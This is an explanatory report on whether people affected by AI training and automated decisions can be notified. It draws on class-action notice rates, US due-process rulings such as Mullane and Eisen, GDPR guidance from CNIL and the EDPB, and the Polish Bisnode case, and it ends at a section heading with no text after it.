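# Can people affected by large-scale AI training or deployment be notified?

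## What it takes to notify someone and how success is measured

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models on the work and personal data of very large numbers of people. Companies and public bodies then use AI systems to sort, score and serve millions more, and these systems may judge or harm some of them. Notifying the people affected in either way means telling them what happened and what they can do about it. Courts, companies and regulators already attempt this on a large scale in class actions (lawsuits that a few people bring on behalf of many), after data breaches and in product recalls. Whether notification can work for AI is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the person was affected.

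A novelist whose book was among the pirated files that the AI company Anthropic downloaded could search a public database by title, author or ISBN to learn whether the settlement of the authors' lawsuit covered her, as Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* (2026) explains. First payments were due in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026). Notification is harder for a man of fifty-five who has applied for dozens of jobs through sites that run on software from Workday, a supplier of personnel systems, and been rejected by automated email. Employers can switch Workday's AI matching feature on or off, so he cannot tell whether any software ranked him, and he has no list to search. A lawsuit over age discrimination may eventually bring him a letter, but the parties were still fighting over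 it in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### What training and deployment leave on file

Training affected the novelist, and deployment, the use of a finished system on real cases, may have affected the job applicant. Training and deployment leave different records, and whether someone can be sent a letter depends largely on those records.

Books are close to the best case for notifying people about training, because a book has a title, an ISBN and a publisher with an author to pay. Scraped data, which software copies automatically from websites, usually comes with none of these. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a public training set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Each entry consists of an image's web address, the accompanying text and technical details such as the image's size, with no field for whom to contact.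 Some entries would help a determined searcher (an estimated 136,000 images, at least, show résumés), but most would not. It is also unclear whom to look for. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person in a photograph from the copyright owner and the uploader, and these may be three different people. A platform that trains on its own users' posts can notify them much more easily, since it has an account for each user and usually an email address.

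Deployment tends to leave better records than training, because a system that scores applicants has to receive their applications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) in the Workday case noted that the company could see which employers had enabled AI features, hosted the applicants' data, and could look up match scores if its customers consented. Where ages were missing, the judge expected graduation years to serve as a rough substitute. But being in these records proves less than being in a training set, because a low match score does not by itself show discrimination, while every author on the settlement's list had a book copied.

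Some people harmed by a deployed system do not appear in anyone's records. A woman whose face appears in a stranger's fake video, for example, never signed up for the tool that made it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that developers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects unless the people affected report them, and that even the number of users harmed can be hard to assess when a company first files a report. When a company cannot identify the people affected, they have to contact the company first.

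### Four steps that multiply

Whatever the scheme, four things must happen before anyone gets help. Somebody has to identify the person and find a way to contact them. A message has to reach them. They have to respond, if the scheme asks them to. And the remedy has to arrive, whether that is payment, deletion, correction, an explanation, a new decision or a day in court. These are the forms of recourse, the things a notified person can obtain. Each step loses people, and the losses multiply:

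**share helped = identification rate × reach × response rate × share of responses that succeed**

Each rate applies only to the people who got through the previous step. Suppose an AI system affected 1,000,000 people and the company can identify 80% of them, or 800,000. Its messages reach 90% of those, or 720,000. If 5% of the people reached respond, the company gets 36,000 responses, which is 3.6% of the original million.

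The 5% is in line with the findings of *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study of 149 settlements in which people had to file a claim. In the median case, 9% of those sent a notice filed one, while the average weighted toward larger settlements was 4%. Administrators approved 86% of the claims, and claimants cashed 77% of the cheques. At those rates, about 23,800 of the 36,000 respondents, or 2.4% of everyone affected, would be paid.

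Because the identification, reach and response rates are multiplied together, a 10% proportional gain in any one of them raises the number of respondents by 10%. The best one to improve therefore depends on how much room each has left and how much the improvement would cost. Perfect identification would raise the number of respondents from 36,000 to 45,000, perfect reach would raise it to 40,000, and the two together would raise it to 50,000. Raising the response rate from 5% to 10% would bring it to 72,000 without identifying or reaching anyone else. Reminders may be one way to do this. The FTC found claims rates more than twice as high in settlements that contacted people at least twice, but only 15 settlements did so, and the comparison cannot show that the reminders were the cause.

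The advice changes when the developer can identify few of the people affected. If the million people appear in scraped photographs and the developer can identify 1% of them, the same reach and response rates produce 450 respondents, and doubling the response rate produces only 900. The developer would then do better to work on identifying more people, or to choose a remedy that doesn't require identifying them.

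A settlement can also skip the response step. Some settlements in the FTC's sample posted cheques without asking for a claim, and recipients cashed 55% of them. At that rate, 440,000 of the 800,000 identified people in the example would be paid. The 55% already allows for imperfect reach, because an undelivered cheque counts as uncashed. The comparison is rough, since companies that can post cheques unprompted tend to already have good customer records. The formula also doesn't account for differences among the people identified. The last people a company identifies probably have the oldest addresses and the weakest connection to it, and they may well respond less than the first.

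### Kinds of notice, and what silence means

Direct notice is a message sent to a named person by post, email or text, or within an app. US class-action rules require it for every class member whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort. Data breach law also starts with direct notice. The California Civil Code's *Section 1798.82* (2022) requires a business to tell residents about a breach if an intruder acquired their unencrypted personal information.

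Public notice is information addressed to everyone, through a website, the press, advertising or social media. The notifier doesn't need anyone's name, because readers work out for themselves whether the notice concerns them. This combines the first two terms of the formula into one, the share of all affected people who saw the notice.

Substitute notice is public notice that a law allows when direct notice would cost too much or contact details are missing. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has a similar exception for organisations that obtained personal data from a source other than the person it describes. According to *PETLP* (2025), a guide to handling social media data in AI research, researchers who rely on this exception must document why individual notices would take disproportionate effort, weigh that effort against the possible harm and publish a privacy notice.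 European regulators read the exception narrowly, including for web scraping. Similarly, the judge in the Workday case would consider social media notices only if targeted ones proved impossible.

Schemes also differ in whether people must act to be included (opt-in) or to be left out (opt-out). Since most people do nothing, this choice can matter more than anything in the notice. The Workday suit is opt-in, so an applicant who ignores the letter is not part of it. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website's *Learn About Your Four Options and Due Dates* lists the choices in the book settlement as filing a claim, opting out, objecting and doing nothing. That settlement combined the two approaches, since authors who did nothing stayed bound by it, but the money goes to those with valid claims.

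Silence is harder to interpret when the scheme concerns data. If a developer announces that it will train on people's posts unless they object, those who say nothing are included. A low objection rate then looks like consent, whether people are content with the scheme or never heard of it. Hong and colleagues doubt that such opt-outs amount to meaningful consent, because people must first know that a dataset contains their information, then find it and have it removed themselves.

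### A percentage of what?

The usual measures of success sound interchangeable. Their definitions are not.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Identification rate | People with known names and contact details | All affected people |
| Reach | People to whom a notice got through, whether or not they read it | The people sought |
| Response rate | People who do what the notice invites them to do | People notified |
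| Claims rate | People who file a claim, or works with a claim | People notified, or works covered |
| Completion rate | Products repaired, replaced or otherwise dealt with | Products recalled, often less those no longer available |

Reach produces the most impressive figures, partly because it is the least demanding measure. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, defines it in its *Judges' Class Action Notice and Claims Process Checklist and Plain Language Guide* (2010) as the percentage of a class exposed to a notice. It calls 70–95% reasonable and gives a median of 87% for approved plans. People can be exposed to a notice without reading it. In the ten settlements for which the FTC had figures, recipients opened 14% of the emails sent.

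Measured success depends as much on what is counted as on how strict the standard is. In the book settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) reported that notices to 506,194 of 594,945 potential class members, or 85%, did not come back as undeliverable. Those people accounted for 99.5% of the listed works, since a work counts if even one of its rightsholders is reachable. Claims came in for 91.3% of the listed works, a very high rate for a class action, which shows how well the settlement served the works it covered. Measuring how much of the copying it dealt with requires comparing the claims with all the works in the pirate datasets. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) puts that total at around seven million, most of them outside the settlement because they were foreign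 or had no US copyright registration. The claims cover about 6% of that total.

Claims rates can be misleadingly high or low. The FTC divided claims by the number of people sent direct notice, and in eight settlements the rate ranged from 219% to 3,263% because people who had seen an advertisement also filed claims but weren't counted in the denominator. When every owner of a product gets a notice but only those whose product failed can claim, the rate looks very low even if every eligible owner files.

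*Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report to Congress*, by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, excludes exported, stolen, scrapped and otherwise unavailable vehicles when calculating the completion rate for car recalls. If a maker recalls 100,000 cars, 10,000 of them no longer exist or have left the country, and dealers fix 63,000, the completion rate is 70% rather than 63%. A later NHTSA report uses the same formula and measures the rate at the fifth quarterly report, by which time owners have had more than a year to act. A completion rate also measures the end of the process, when someone has dealt with the car, while a claims rate counts forms that an administrator may still reject. A 70% completion rate and a 4% claims rate therefore don't show that car owners are more conscientious than consumers, because the two rates differ in at least the unit counted, the denominator and the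 step measured.

### Three positions and where they part

One view is that whoever trains or deploys an AI system should tell each affected person directly, because people cannot use a right they do not know they have. Another is that public notice with a right to object is enough, and is often the most that anyone can do. A third is that companies should pay people, correct decisions or change their systems without waiting for anyone to respond.

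The disagreement is partly about whether affected people can be found. Supporters of direct notice are thinking of job applicants and published authors, who mostly can be, while supporters of public notice are thinking of people in scraped photographs, who mostly can't. It is harder to decide whether a developer without a contact list should have to build one, because that would mean collecting more personal data about people who may already object to how much it has collected. The number of people affected is a weaker reason not to notify them. Workday warned that notice could go to hundreds of millions of people, and the judge held that the size of the group was no reason to withhold it.

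They also interpret low response rates differently. Better notices will help if people ignore them because they look like junk mail, but will help less if the claim form is the obstacle. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices*, a post from the consumer advocacy group, argues that the form is the obstacle, because few people file claims but most cash the cheques they get. It recommends that settlements avoid claim forms wherever possible.

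Cost also depends on how many people respond. At a dollar per letter, writing to the 800,000 identified people in the example costs about $22 per respondent. That is a small expense for a remedy worth thousands of dollars, but it makes no sense for one worth ten. The Federal Judicial Center advises judges that an opt-out class may be inappropriate if the settlement cannot justify the cost of reaching most class members.

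People who are notified may still be unable to act on what they learn. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance documents, found that no document in effect in its collection gave claimants an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role or to have an AI-related error corrected. General laws on discrimination, privacy and copyright may still apply, as they do in the two lawsuits. Where they do not, a notice can offer little beyond the information itself. Supporters of direct notice can reply that the information still has some value, because people who know that a system judged them are better able to report harms that its developer cannot see.

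## The case for telling each affected person

People who favour direct notice argue that people can't pursue claims they don't know about. A rejected applicant may have a good discrimination claim, for example, and an author may have money to claim. The best-known legal statement of this idea is in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co* (1950), where the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the right to be heard "has little reality or worth unless one is informed" that a case is under way. Notice also lets people decide for themselves whether to pursue a case or let it go.

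Supporters of direct notice also think it unfair to make people whom a company may have wronged find out for themselves whether they were affected. The company chose to train a model on their material or score their job applications, and it holds most of the records. It can search those records once, whereas without direct notice everyone who might be affected has to search separately. If a million people each spent ten minutes checking a website, that would take about 167,000 hours in total, and people who had never heard of the AI system would not check at all.

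American courts worked out much of the reasoning in disputes over trust funds and share trading.

### A real attempt to inform

Central Hanover, a New York bank, had pooled 113 trusts, worth nearly $3 million, into one fund. In 1947 it asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end every beneficiary's right to sue over how the bank had managed the money during the period the accounts covered. The bank announced the case only in a local newspaper, once a week for four weeks, as state law allowed. The notice listed the trusts but didn't name their beneficiaries.

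The Court held that this was not enough. Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away life, liberty or property, requires notice "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case and give them a chance to object. The sender must choose a method that someone who really wanted to inform the absent person might use. Justice Jackson, who wrote the opinion, thought a cost-conscious businessman would not rely on a newspaper to reach people whose addresses were in his files. The bank was already sending these people their income. Similarly, an AI company whose platform emails users about every new feature would find it hard to explain why it mentioned training on their posts only in a revised privacy policy.

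The bank's duty to notify people depended on what it knew about them. It had to write to beneficiaries whose addresses were on its books. A newspaper notice was enough for people it could not trace with due diligence, although the Court admitted that such notice was probably futile. The bank also did not have to search for people with remote or future interests whose names did not come up in the ordinary course of business. In 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Mullane* to hearings on compensation for land that public authorities take, and found newspaper notice alone inadequate in that case because nothing prevented direct notice.

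The Court accepted that some letters would not arrive, because the beneficiaries all had the same interest in the fund. If one of them objected successfully, everyone gained, so reaching most of them protected the rest. That reasoning fits a fault in an AI system that affects everyone alike, since a single complaint might get it fixed. But it is a poor fit for a job rejection, because an applicant who never gets the letter may lose a claim that nobody else will make for her.

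### The price of 2.25 million letters

Writing to the bank's known beneficiaries would have cost little, but in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974), the letters would have cost far more than the plaintiff, Eisen, could hope to win. He had traded shares in odd lots, meaning fewer than a hundred at a time. In 1966 he sued the New York Stock Exchange and the two brokerage firms that handled 99% of such trades, alleging excessive charges.

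About six million investors belonged to the proposed class. The trial judge found that the parties could identify 2.25 million of them (37.5%) by name and address, mostly by matching different brokers' computer records. Writing to those 2.25 million at ten cents a letter would cost $225,000, while Eisen's stake was $70.

The judge proposed a cheaper plan, costing $21,720. Letters would go to the Exchange's member firms, to banks with large trust departments, to about 2,000 investors with ten or more trades and to 5,000 others chosen at random. Newspaper notices would cover everyone else. The judge concluded that Eisen would probably win, and so ordered the defendants to pay 90% of the bill.

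The Supreme Court rejected both the plan and the order to pay. It held that every class member whom the parties could identify with reasonable effort had to get individual notice, and that the rules did not let courts tailor this requirement "to fit the pocketbooks of particular plaintiffs". Eisen had to pay for the notice because he had brought the suit. He refused, and eight years after he filed the suit, the Court ordered the dismissal of the class action as he had defined it.

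*Eisen* therefore supports the case for direct notice by treating it as owed to each identifiable person, whatever the cost, but undermines that case by making the person complaining pay for it. The New York State Trial Lawyers Association had warned the Court, in a brief supporting Eisen, that class members would lose any realistic access to the courts if the case depended on what one plaintiff could afford. The letters may well have been worth sending. If the identifiable investors had an average of only $7 at stake, a tenth of Eisen's claim, their claims totaled $15.75 million, seventy times the cost of writing to them. But no single investor had a reason to pay for the letters.

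A reason not to make the defendant pay at that stage is that nobody has yet proved it did anything wrong. The Court took a similar line four years later in a securities fraud case, *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders*. It held that a judge could not make the defendant spend over $16,000 on identifying class members when the plaintiffs could have had the work done for the same price, according to K&L Gates' *Oppenheimer Fund, Inc. v. Sanders, 437 U.S. 340 (1978)* (2004). So the principle that whoever caused the problem should find the people affected is easiest to apply after a judgment, a settlement or an admission.

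Justice Douglas, dissenting in part in *Eisen*, suggested a way to make notice much cheaper. Brokers already wrote regularly to some of the investors, including 150,000 in a payroll plan that Merrill Lynch ran. Telling them about the case might take one more sheet in a regular mailing, or one more paragraph on a statement. Companies that run apps are in much the same position today, and they can add a notice without printing anything.

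The rule the Court applied in *Eisen* survives almost unchanged. In class actions for damages, Rule 23(c)(2)(B) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2018) requires judges to ensure that the class gets the best practicable notice, and that every member whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort is notified individually. Since 1 December 2018, the rule has stated that notice may be sent by one or more of "United States mail, electronic means, or other appropriate means". It had never mentioned electronic notice before, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *As of December 1, New Rules Alter Class Action Notices* (2018).

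The amendment does not make email the default. The National Law Review's *Amendments to Rule 23* reports that the drafting committee advised courts to consider whether class members are likely to have access to the technology. Guidelines published by George Washington University's law school recommend whatever means, or combination of means, is most likely to be effective in the case. Email would remove most of the postage bill that ended Eisen's class action, but it may not inform people as well as a letter would, since most of the settlement emails the FTC could track went unopened.

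The requirement does not cover class actions that seek only a change in the defendant's conduct, so a suit asking a court to make a company fix its hiring software might go ahead without a letter to every applicant.

### Extending the duty to automated decisions

In *Mullane* and *Eisen*, people were owed notice because a court was about to settle their legal rights permanently. An employer ranking applicants isn't doing that, and constitutional due process applies to governments rather than companies. Legal scholars who want notice of automated decisions have therefore had to argue for it, starting with government agencies, which due process already binds.

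*Technological Due Process* (Danielle Citron, 2008) examines software that US agencies used to decide who received welfare benefits, who owed child support and who could board a plane. Systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits without warning. Some people whom the software wrongly listed as owing child support never received notice of the supposed debt. Others got letters that explained very little, which was especially common where the software kept no record of how it reached decisions. Colorado's system prompted caseworkers to say whether a claimant was a "beggar", a question with no basis in federal or state food stamp policy. Someone who lost food stamps because of the answer could not have learned that from a letter giving only the result.

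Part of Citron's solution is for agencies to buy systems that log the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, creating an audit trail. Agencies can then use this log to tell the person affected what the system decided, on what evidence and by what process. Building the log costs money at the start, but each further notice costs little. If one claimant's challenge exposes a mistake in the code, programmers can fix it for every later case. Citron argues that courts miss this benefit when they weigh the cost of expert testimony against one person's claim.

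Crawford and Schultz (2013), in *Big Data and Due Process*, extended the argument to private companies. Privacy notices usually describe the data a company collects, which is little help when the harm comes from something the company infers later. The retailer Target, for example, predicted from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant. Crawford and Schultz would require notice of such predictions as well. A company that used search-engine queries to assess job applicants would have to tell every applicant. After making a prediction about someone, a company would have to tell them at least what the prediction concerned and how to access the record behind it. Crawford and Schultz would also require more procedure for serious decisions, such as those about health and policing, than for advertising.

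They concede that individual notice does not suit opportunities that people never see. A woman whose profile keeps a loan advertisement off her screen has not applied for anything, so there is no obvious moment to notify her and she has no reason to ask. For such cases, they suggest oversight and audits by public agencies.

Later work still supported notice but relied on it less. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argued that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that misjudged them, and that regulators should test the scoring systems. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) argued that agencies should adopt automated tools only where the tools strengthen the agencies' legitimacy. If this is right, clear notice does not make up for adopting a system that the agency should never have used.

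### With a list and without one

The argument for direct notice is strongest where someone has or can build a list of the people affected. Benefit agencies and hiring platforms hold applications. In the Anthropic case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the settlement administrator had to assemble its list from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial sources such as Amazon. Notice can also begin with an incomplete list. In the Workday case, the same court refused to treat scale as a reason not to notify people, and it left open further rounds of notice if the first list turned out to miss some of them.

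A sceptic can reply that many notices are a formality. Under *Mullane*, courts judge the sender's effort rather than the result, so a letter can satisfy a court and still change nothing for the person who receives it. Eisen himself argued that individual letters were unnecessary, because no investor had enough at stake to leave the class and sue alone. The Court ruled against him because the rule allowed no exception, but it did not refute his practical point.

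Supporters reasonably answer that a useless notice should be replaced with a better one. The amended Rule 23, as the American Association for Justice sets it out, calls for "plain, easily understood language". Citron cites a 1974 appeals court ruling that a benefits notice violated due process because it didn't tell people why their payments had gone down. The omission was especially harmful because people tend to assume a government agency is right.

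Supporters of notifying each person can also say that knowledge has value even if nobody acts on it. Crawford and Schultz take this idea from the legal scholars Martin Redish and Lawrence Marshall, who call it revelation. People may want to know why something happened to them so that they can protect their reputation, use the information politically or make sense of their own lives. This argument is persuasive when someone has been refused a job or lost a benefit, but much less so when someone's holiday photograph is one of billions in a training set.

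The more serious objection is that the duty to notify people directly does not apply in the AI training cases where it is most needed. Under *Mullane*, public notice is enough for people who cannot be traced, and even with individual letters, about 3.75 million investors in *Eisen* would have had to rely on newspapers. A developer using scraped photographs could follow both rulings and write to almost nobody, so in that case the rulings support public notice rather than direct notice.

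One reply is that developers who can't identify the people affected are partly responsible for that. The agencies Citron studied often couldn't explain their decisions because they had bought software that kept no audit trail. A developer that deletes the source address and account name attached to a photograph has made a similar choice, and excusing it from notifying people would reward companies for throwing records away. This is a good argument for keeping information the developer already has, but a poor one for gathering more, for instance by running face recognition on strangers' photographs, which many of them would probably mind more than the training.

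Low identification rates would be the strongest evidence against telling each affected person. If organisations that tried hard to trace people kept finding only a few percent of them, direct notice would do nothing for nearly everyone affected. Low response rates would also weaken the case, but only if the organisations had sent a clear message, more than once, to a working address, offering something worth having. Otherwise, the low response would mostly reflect the quality of the notice.

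Some arguments for telling each affected person would hold even if very few people responded. People are owed the chance to leave a case before a court extinguishes their claims, however few take it. If one successful complaint would fix a system for everyone, a handful of replies may be enough.

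## The case for public notice and a right to object

A developer that trains a language model on old forum posts may have no email address for any of the millions of people who wrote them. People who favour public notice say the developer should instead state publicly what it collected and why, and leave out the posts of anyone who objects.

Privacy gives them a better argument than cost does. To write to someone who posts as "nightgardener", the developer would have to find her real name and address, perhaps by looking for the same username on other sites or piecing together details from her posts. Doing this for everyone would create a file linking millions of pseudonymous posts to real names and addresses. Many of those people chose a pseudonym to prevent that, and a thief who got the file could do them more harm than the training. The AI industry group EAIF (2026) sees a similar paradox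 in rules that would make developers detect and remove sensitive data, since detecting it means processing it.

With a right to object, only the people who object need to identify themselves. Nightgardener has to hear about the training first, but then she can send the developer her user name and ask it to leave her posts out, while everyone else stays anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepts part of this argument. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the board concedes that after large-scale scraping it is often difficult or impracticable, and sometimes objectively impossible, to identify and inform people effectively. It also all but rules out asking for consent, because a scraper has no direct relationship with the people concerned. Private developers usually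 rely instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets an organisation use personal data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. This basis comes with a right to object, which is therefore the main control the law offers someone in a scraped dataset.

### What the GDPR requires of a scraper

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when an organisation gets personal data from somewhere other than the person the data describe. The organisation must tell that person who it is and how to contact it, why it is using the data and on what legal basis, what kinds of data it holds, where they came from, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. It must also explain the person's rights, including the rights to object and to complain to a regulator.

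*Informing data subjects* (2026), guidance on AI training from CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives the deadline for informing people as one month after the organisation obtained their data, or sooner if it contacts them or passes the data on before then. A developer that scraped a forum on 1 March would normally have until about 1 April to inform everyone who posted there.

Article 14(5)(b) is an exception that serves as the GDPR's version of substitute notice. The organisation need not inform people individually if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort, or defeat or seriously hamper the purpose of using the data. It must then protect people in other ways, including by making largely the same information public.

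Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a developer that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes doesn't have to keep or collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. People then lose the rights in Articles 15 to 20, such as access, correction and erasure, unless they supply enough information for the developer to find their data. They keep the right to object, which is in Article 21. That right may not help much in practice, because a developer can't exclude someone's posts if it can't find them, and an objection made after training may come too late to change the model.

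### Email customers, publish for strangers

CNIL applies the exception case by case. Developers weigh the burden of informing people individually against the intrusion. The burden depends on whether they have contact details, how old the details are, how many people there are and what the messages would cost. The intrusion depends on how sensitive the data are, how easily they identify someone and what safeguards are in place.

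In some cases, it is easy to decide how to notify people. A company that wants to train on its customers' data and still has their email addresses should always email them. A developer that lawfully scrapes unnamed comments whose content might still identify their authors will usually need only a general notice on its website, because finding out who wrote them would mean collecting more identifying data.

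When data name people directly, CNIL does not let developers assume that they can skip individual notice. Developers may have to look for contact details or use the messaging system of the website they scraped. The messaging option weakens the claim that a scraper cannot reach anyone, at least where the site has user accounts and lets outsiders send messages. A large volume of data does not by itself justify skipping individual notice. But CNIL thinks individual notice will most often be disproportionate when a developer builds a large language model from many websites, the data pose no risk to the people concerned, and those people cannot be unaware that the data are public.

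Under the guidance, a developer can usually rely on a general notice for pseudonymous posts if it never collects the pseudonyms or doesn't keep them. Supporters of direct notice may find this perverse, because a developer gets an easier duty by discarding the one thing that connects a post to its author. The rule exists because data protection law treats holding fewer identifiers as a protection in itself. But discarding pseudonyms also undermines the right to object. Once the developer has deleted "nightgardener", she can still send in her user name, but the developer has nothing to match it with.

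CNIL says a web page that replaces individual notice should, if possible, contain everything the individual notice would have contained, and people should be able to tell it apart from the terms and conditions. If the developer can't identify people in the data, it has to say so, and CNIL recommends explaining what information someone could send to help it find them. A developer generally has to name its sources if it used only a few, but if it used a great many, it can usually describe the categories, such as news sites or specialist forums, or name a few typical examples.

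CNIL also recommends leaving a reasonable time between telling people and training the model when the data are particularly sensitive. This is only good practice, but an opt-out is far more useful before training than after.

### How far the exception stretches

The EDPB adopted its guidelines on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. They cover private organisations that scrape outside sources, or buy data that others have scraped, to train generative AI. Their transparency section is relevant to whether a commercial developer can use the Article 14(5)(b) exception at all, a question that arises because the article mentions archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics.

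Under the draft, a company training a commercial chatbot can invoke the exception, but has to show why it applies to the data in question. The GDPR introduces the purposes it lists for this exception with the words "in particular", which the EDPB takes to mean that other cases may qualify. The EDPB adds that organisations with other purposes should not rely on the exception "routinely", and that they should take into account the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards.

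Two examples at opposite extremes show when a public notice is enough. In the first, a developer collects a very large volume of material from social media and discussion forums, going back twenty years. The material contains no direct identifiers, and the developer excludes pages that identify people directly. Because it has no link to the people concerned, informing each of them would take disproportionate effort, so it can publish a notice on its website instead. In the second, a developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people. It holds their full names and email addresses and has to inform them individually.

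Much real scraping probably falls between the two. A recent crawl of the open web will contain many names, some email addresses and no complete contact list. The EDPB gives no example of this, but it says developers should weigh effort against impact for the dataset as a whole rather than for each piece of data. That makes the calculation manageable, but it could also leave the few people the developer could easily contact without notice. If 20,000 people in a dataset of ten million have an email address next to their name, an assessment of the whole might excuse the developer from writing to any of them, even though doing so would take very little effort. A rule closer to *Mullane* would require emails to the 20,000 and public notice for the rest.

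The EDPB is stricter than CNIL about sources. It wants developers to list their sources as completely as possible, explain which types are missing and why, and give details of the crawler that collected the data. People who don't know which sites a developer scraped can't tell whether the notice concerns them. Both authorities consider publishing web addresses good practice, and the EDPB would like the addresses to be searchable. This would be closer to the searchable database in the Anthropic book settlement, but a forum user who finds the forum listed still won't know whether her own posts are in the data.

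The draft also suggests an opt-out list, where people could object to the use of their accounts on particular sites before a developer collects any data. The list would be voluntary for developers, one of several measures they can take when people's interests would otherwise outweigh the developer's. Websites can object too, and the EDPB says developers should exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid. A site's objection covers all its users without their having to act, so it may protect more people than individual objections do. But the decision to object rests with the site's owner, whose interests may differ from the users'. The EDPB also warns that the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

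### Addressed to everyone

A website notice is weak because hardly anyone affected has a reason to visit the website. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the EDPB draft, describes the result as "information addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one". It argues that transparency may become a formality where direct notice is hardest to give, and that the EDPB should have asked what transparency can still achieve there. The commentary also reads the exception as essentially reserved for archiving, research and statistics. That is narrower than the draft, which allows a website notice in the forum example without mentioning research. The criticism of website notices doesn't depend on this narrower reading.

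The EDPB notes that scraping often happens without people's knowledge, that they may find it difficult to oppose even when they do know, and that a developer can't show people expected its scraping merely by having published the required information. It encourages developers to inform people more widely, for example through online articles. Scrapers can't send in-app messages to the people affected, as a platform such as Meta can to its own users.

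Defenders can answer that a notice is useful even if few of the people affected read it. Journalists, regulators and campaign groups read notices, and one of them may spot an unlawful source and get it removed for everyone. This is a good reason to publish detailed lists of sources, but a weaker defence of the right to object, which each person has to exercise individually.

### Bisnode and the 6.7 million

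A Polish case allows a rare comparison between people whom a company emailed and people for whom it only posted a web page. The company, Bisnode, which now trades as Dun & Bradstreet, sold reports on businesses. It took much of its information from public registers, including the names and addresses of millions of sole traders. The facts come from *Decision ZSPR.421.3.2018* (2019) by UODO, Poland's data protection authority.

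In April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, Bisnode sent 902,837 emails to the addresses in its database. UODO later credited it with informing 682,439 people. By September, 12,630 people had objected to the use of their data. That is 1.9% of the people informed if all the objectors had received the email, though some may have found the notice on Bisnode's website.

Bisnode relied on its website alone to notify the other 6,671,368 people, nearly ten times as many as it had emailed. It had mobile numbers but no email addresses for 181,142 of them, and only postal addresses for the other 6,490,226. Bisnode claimed that informing them individually would take disproportionate effort. At PLN 5.20 each, registered letters would have cost over PLN 33.7 million, almost as much as its 2018 revenue of PLN 34.8 million. It warned that the burden might force it to stop operating in Poland.

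UODO rejected this argument because the GDPR didn't require registered post and Bisnode could have contacted some people by phone. Bisnode had contacted people directly only where that was nearly free, and otherwise relied on a web page, which UODO treated as an aggravating factor. It fined Bisnode PLN 943,470 (about €220,000) and gave it three months to inform the remaining current and former sole traders. The fine was less than 3% of what Bisnode said the letters would cost, so the order to inform people was by far the heavier penalty. Bisnode reportedly planned to delete the records rather than pay for the postage, which would have ended its use of the data without telling the people affected.

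In December 2019 a Warsaw court upheld only part of this decision. It cancelled the fine, along with the order to inform people who had closed their businesses, because UODO had not established whether Bisnode could reach them. It upheld the order to inform people with active or suspended businesses. According to *Polish court overturns DPA's first GDPR fine*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the court found the website notice insufficient where Bisnode had contact details. It held that effort is disproportionate only when giving notice is nearly impossible, and that expense and organisational burden don't count.

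Poland's supreme administrative court (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny) rejected Bisnode's final appeal in *III OSK 2538/21* (2023). The judges could have ruled against Bisnode just because it had the addresses, but they went further and held that the exception does not cover processing for purely commercial ends. They said that neither the scale of the processing nor the cost of notice mattered. Otherwise, a company that used data about millions of people could escape a duty that a small firm had to pay for in full. UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023) confirms that the regulator still had to reconsider the fine and the position of former traders.

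That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's forum example, in which the number of people helps a developer justify a website notice and nothing suggests a public-interest purpose. The outcomes are easier to reconcile, because Bisnode had postal addresses and the developer in the example has no contact details. A commercial scraper's best argument before a Polish court would be that individual notice is impossible. The judges treated impossibility as a separate ground, and Bisnode never claimed it. But EDPB guidelines don't bind courts, and the Polish judges saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice for an interpretation. Until that court rules, a developer that follows the draft guidelines still runs some legal risk.

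Fewer than one in fifty of the people informed objected, so most of them either didn't mind the use of their business details or didn't care enough to reply. But if the people Bisnode never contacted had objected at the same rate, they would have sent about 123,000 more objections. At PLN 5.20 a letter, notifying them would have cost about PLN 280, or €65, per objection. That may be more than an objection is worth when the address is already in a public register.

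Silence can also be misleading, because people who never see a notice are unlikely to object. Suppose a developer scrapes posts by ten million people and its web page reaches 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If those readers object at the same 1.9% rate, the developer receives 190 objections and can report that more than 99.99% of people raised none. If it had reached everyone by email, the same rate would have produced 190,000. The 0.1% is only an assumption, and people may feel more strongly about their forum posts than about their business addresses. But without knowing how many people a notice reached, nobody can tell whether 190 objections came from 10,000 readers or ten million.

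### What the Digital Omnibus would change

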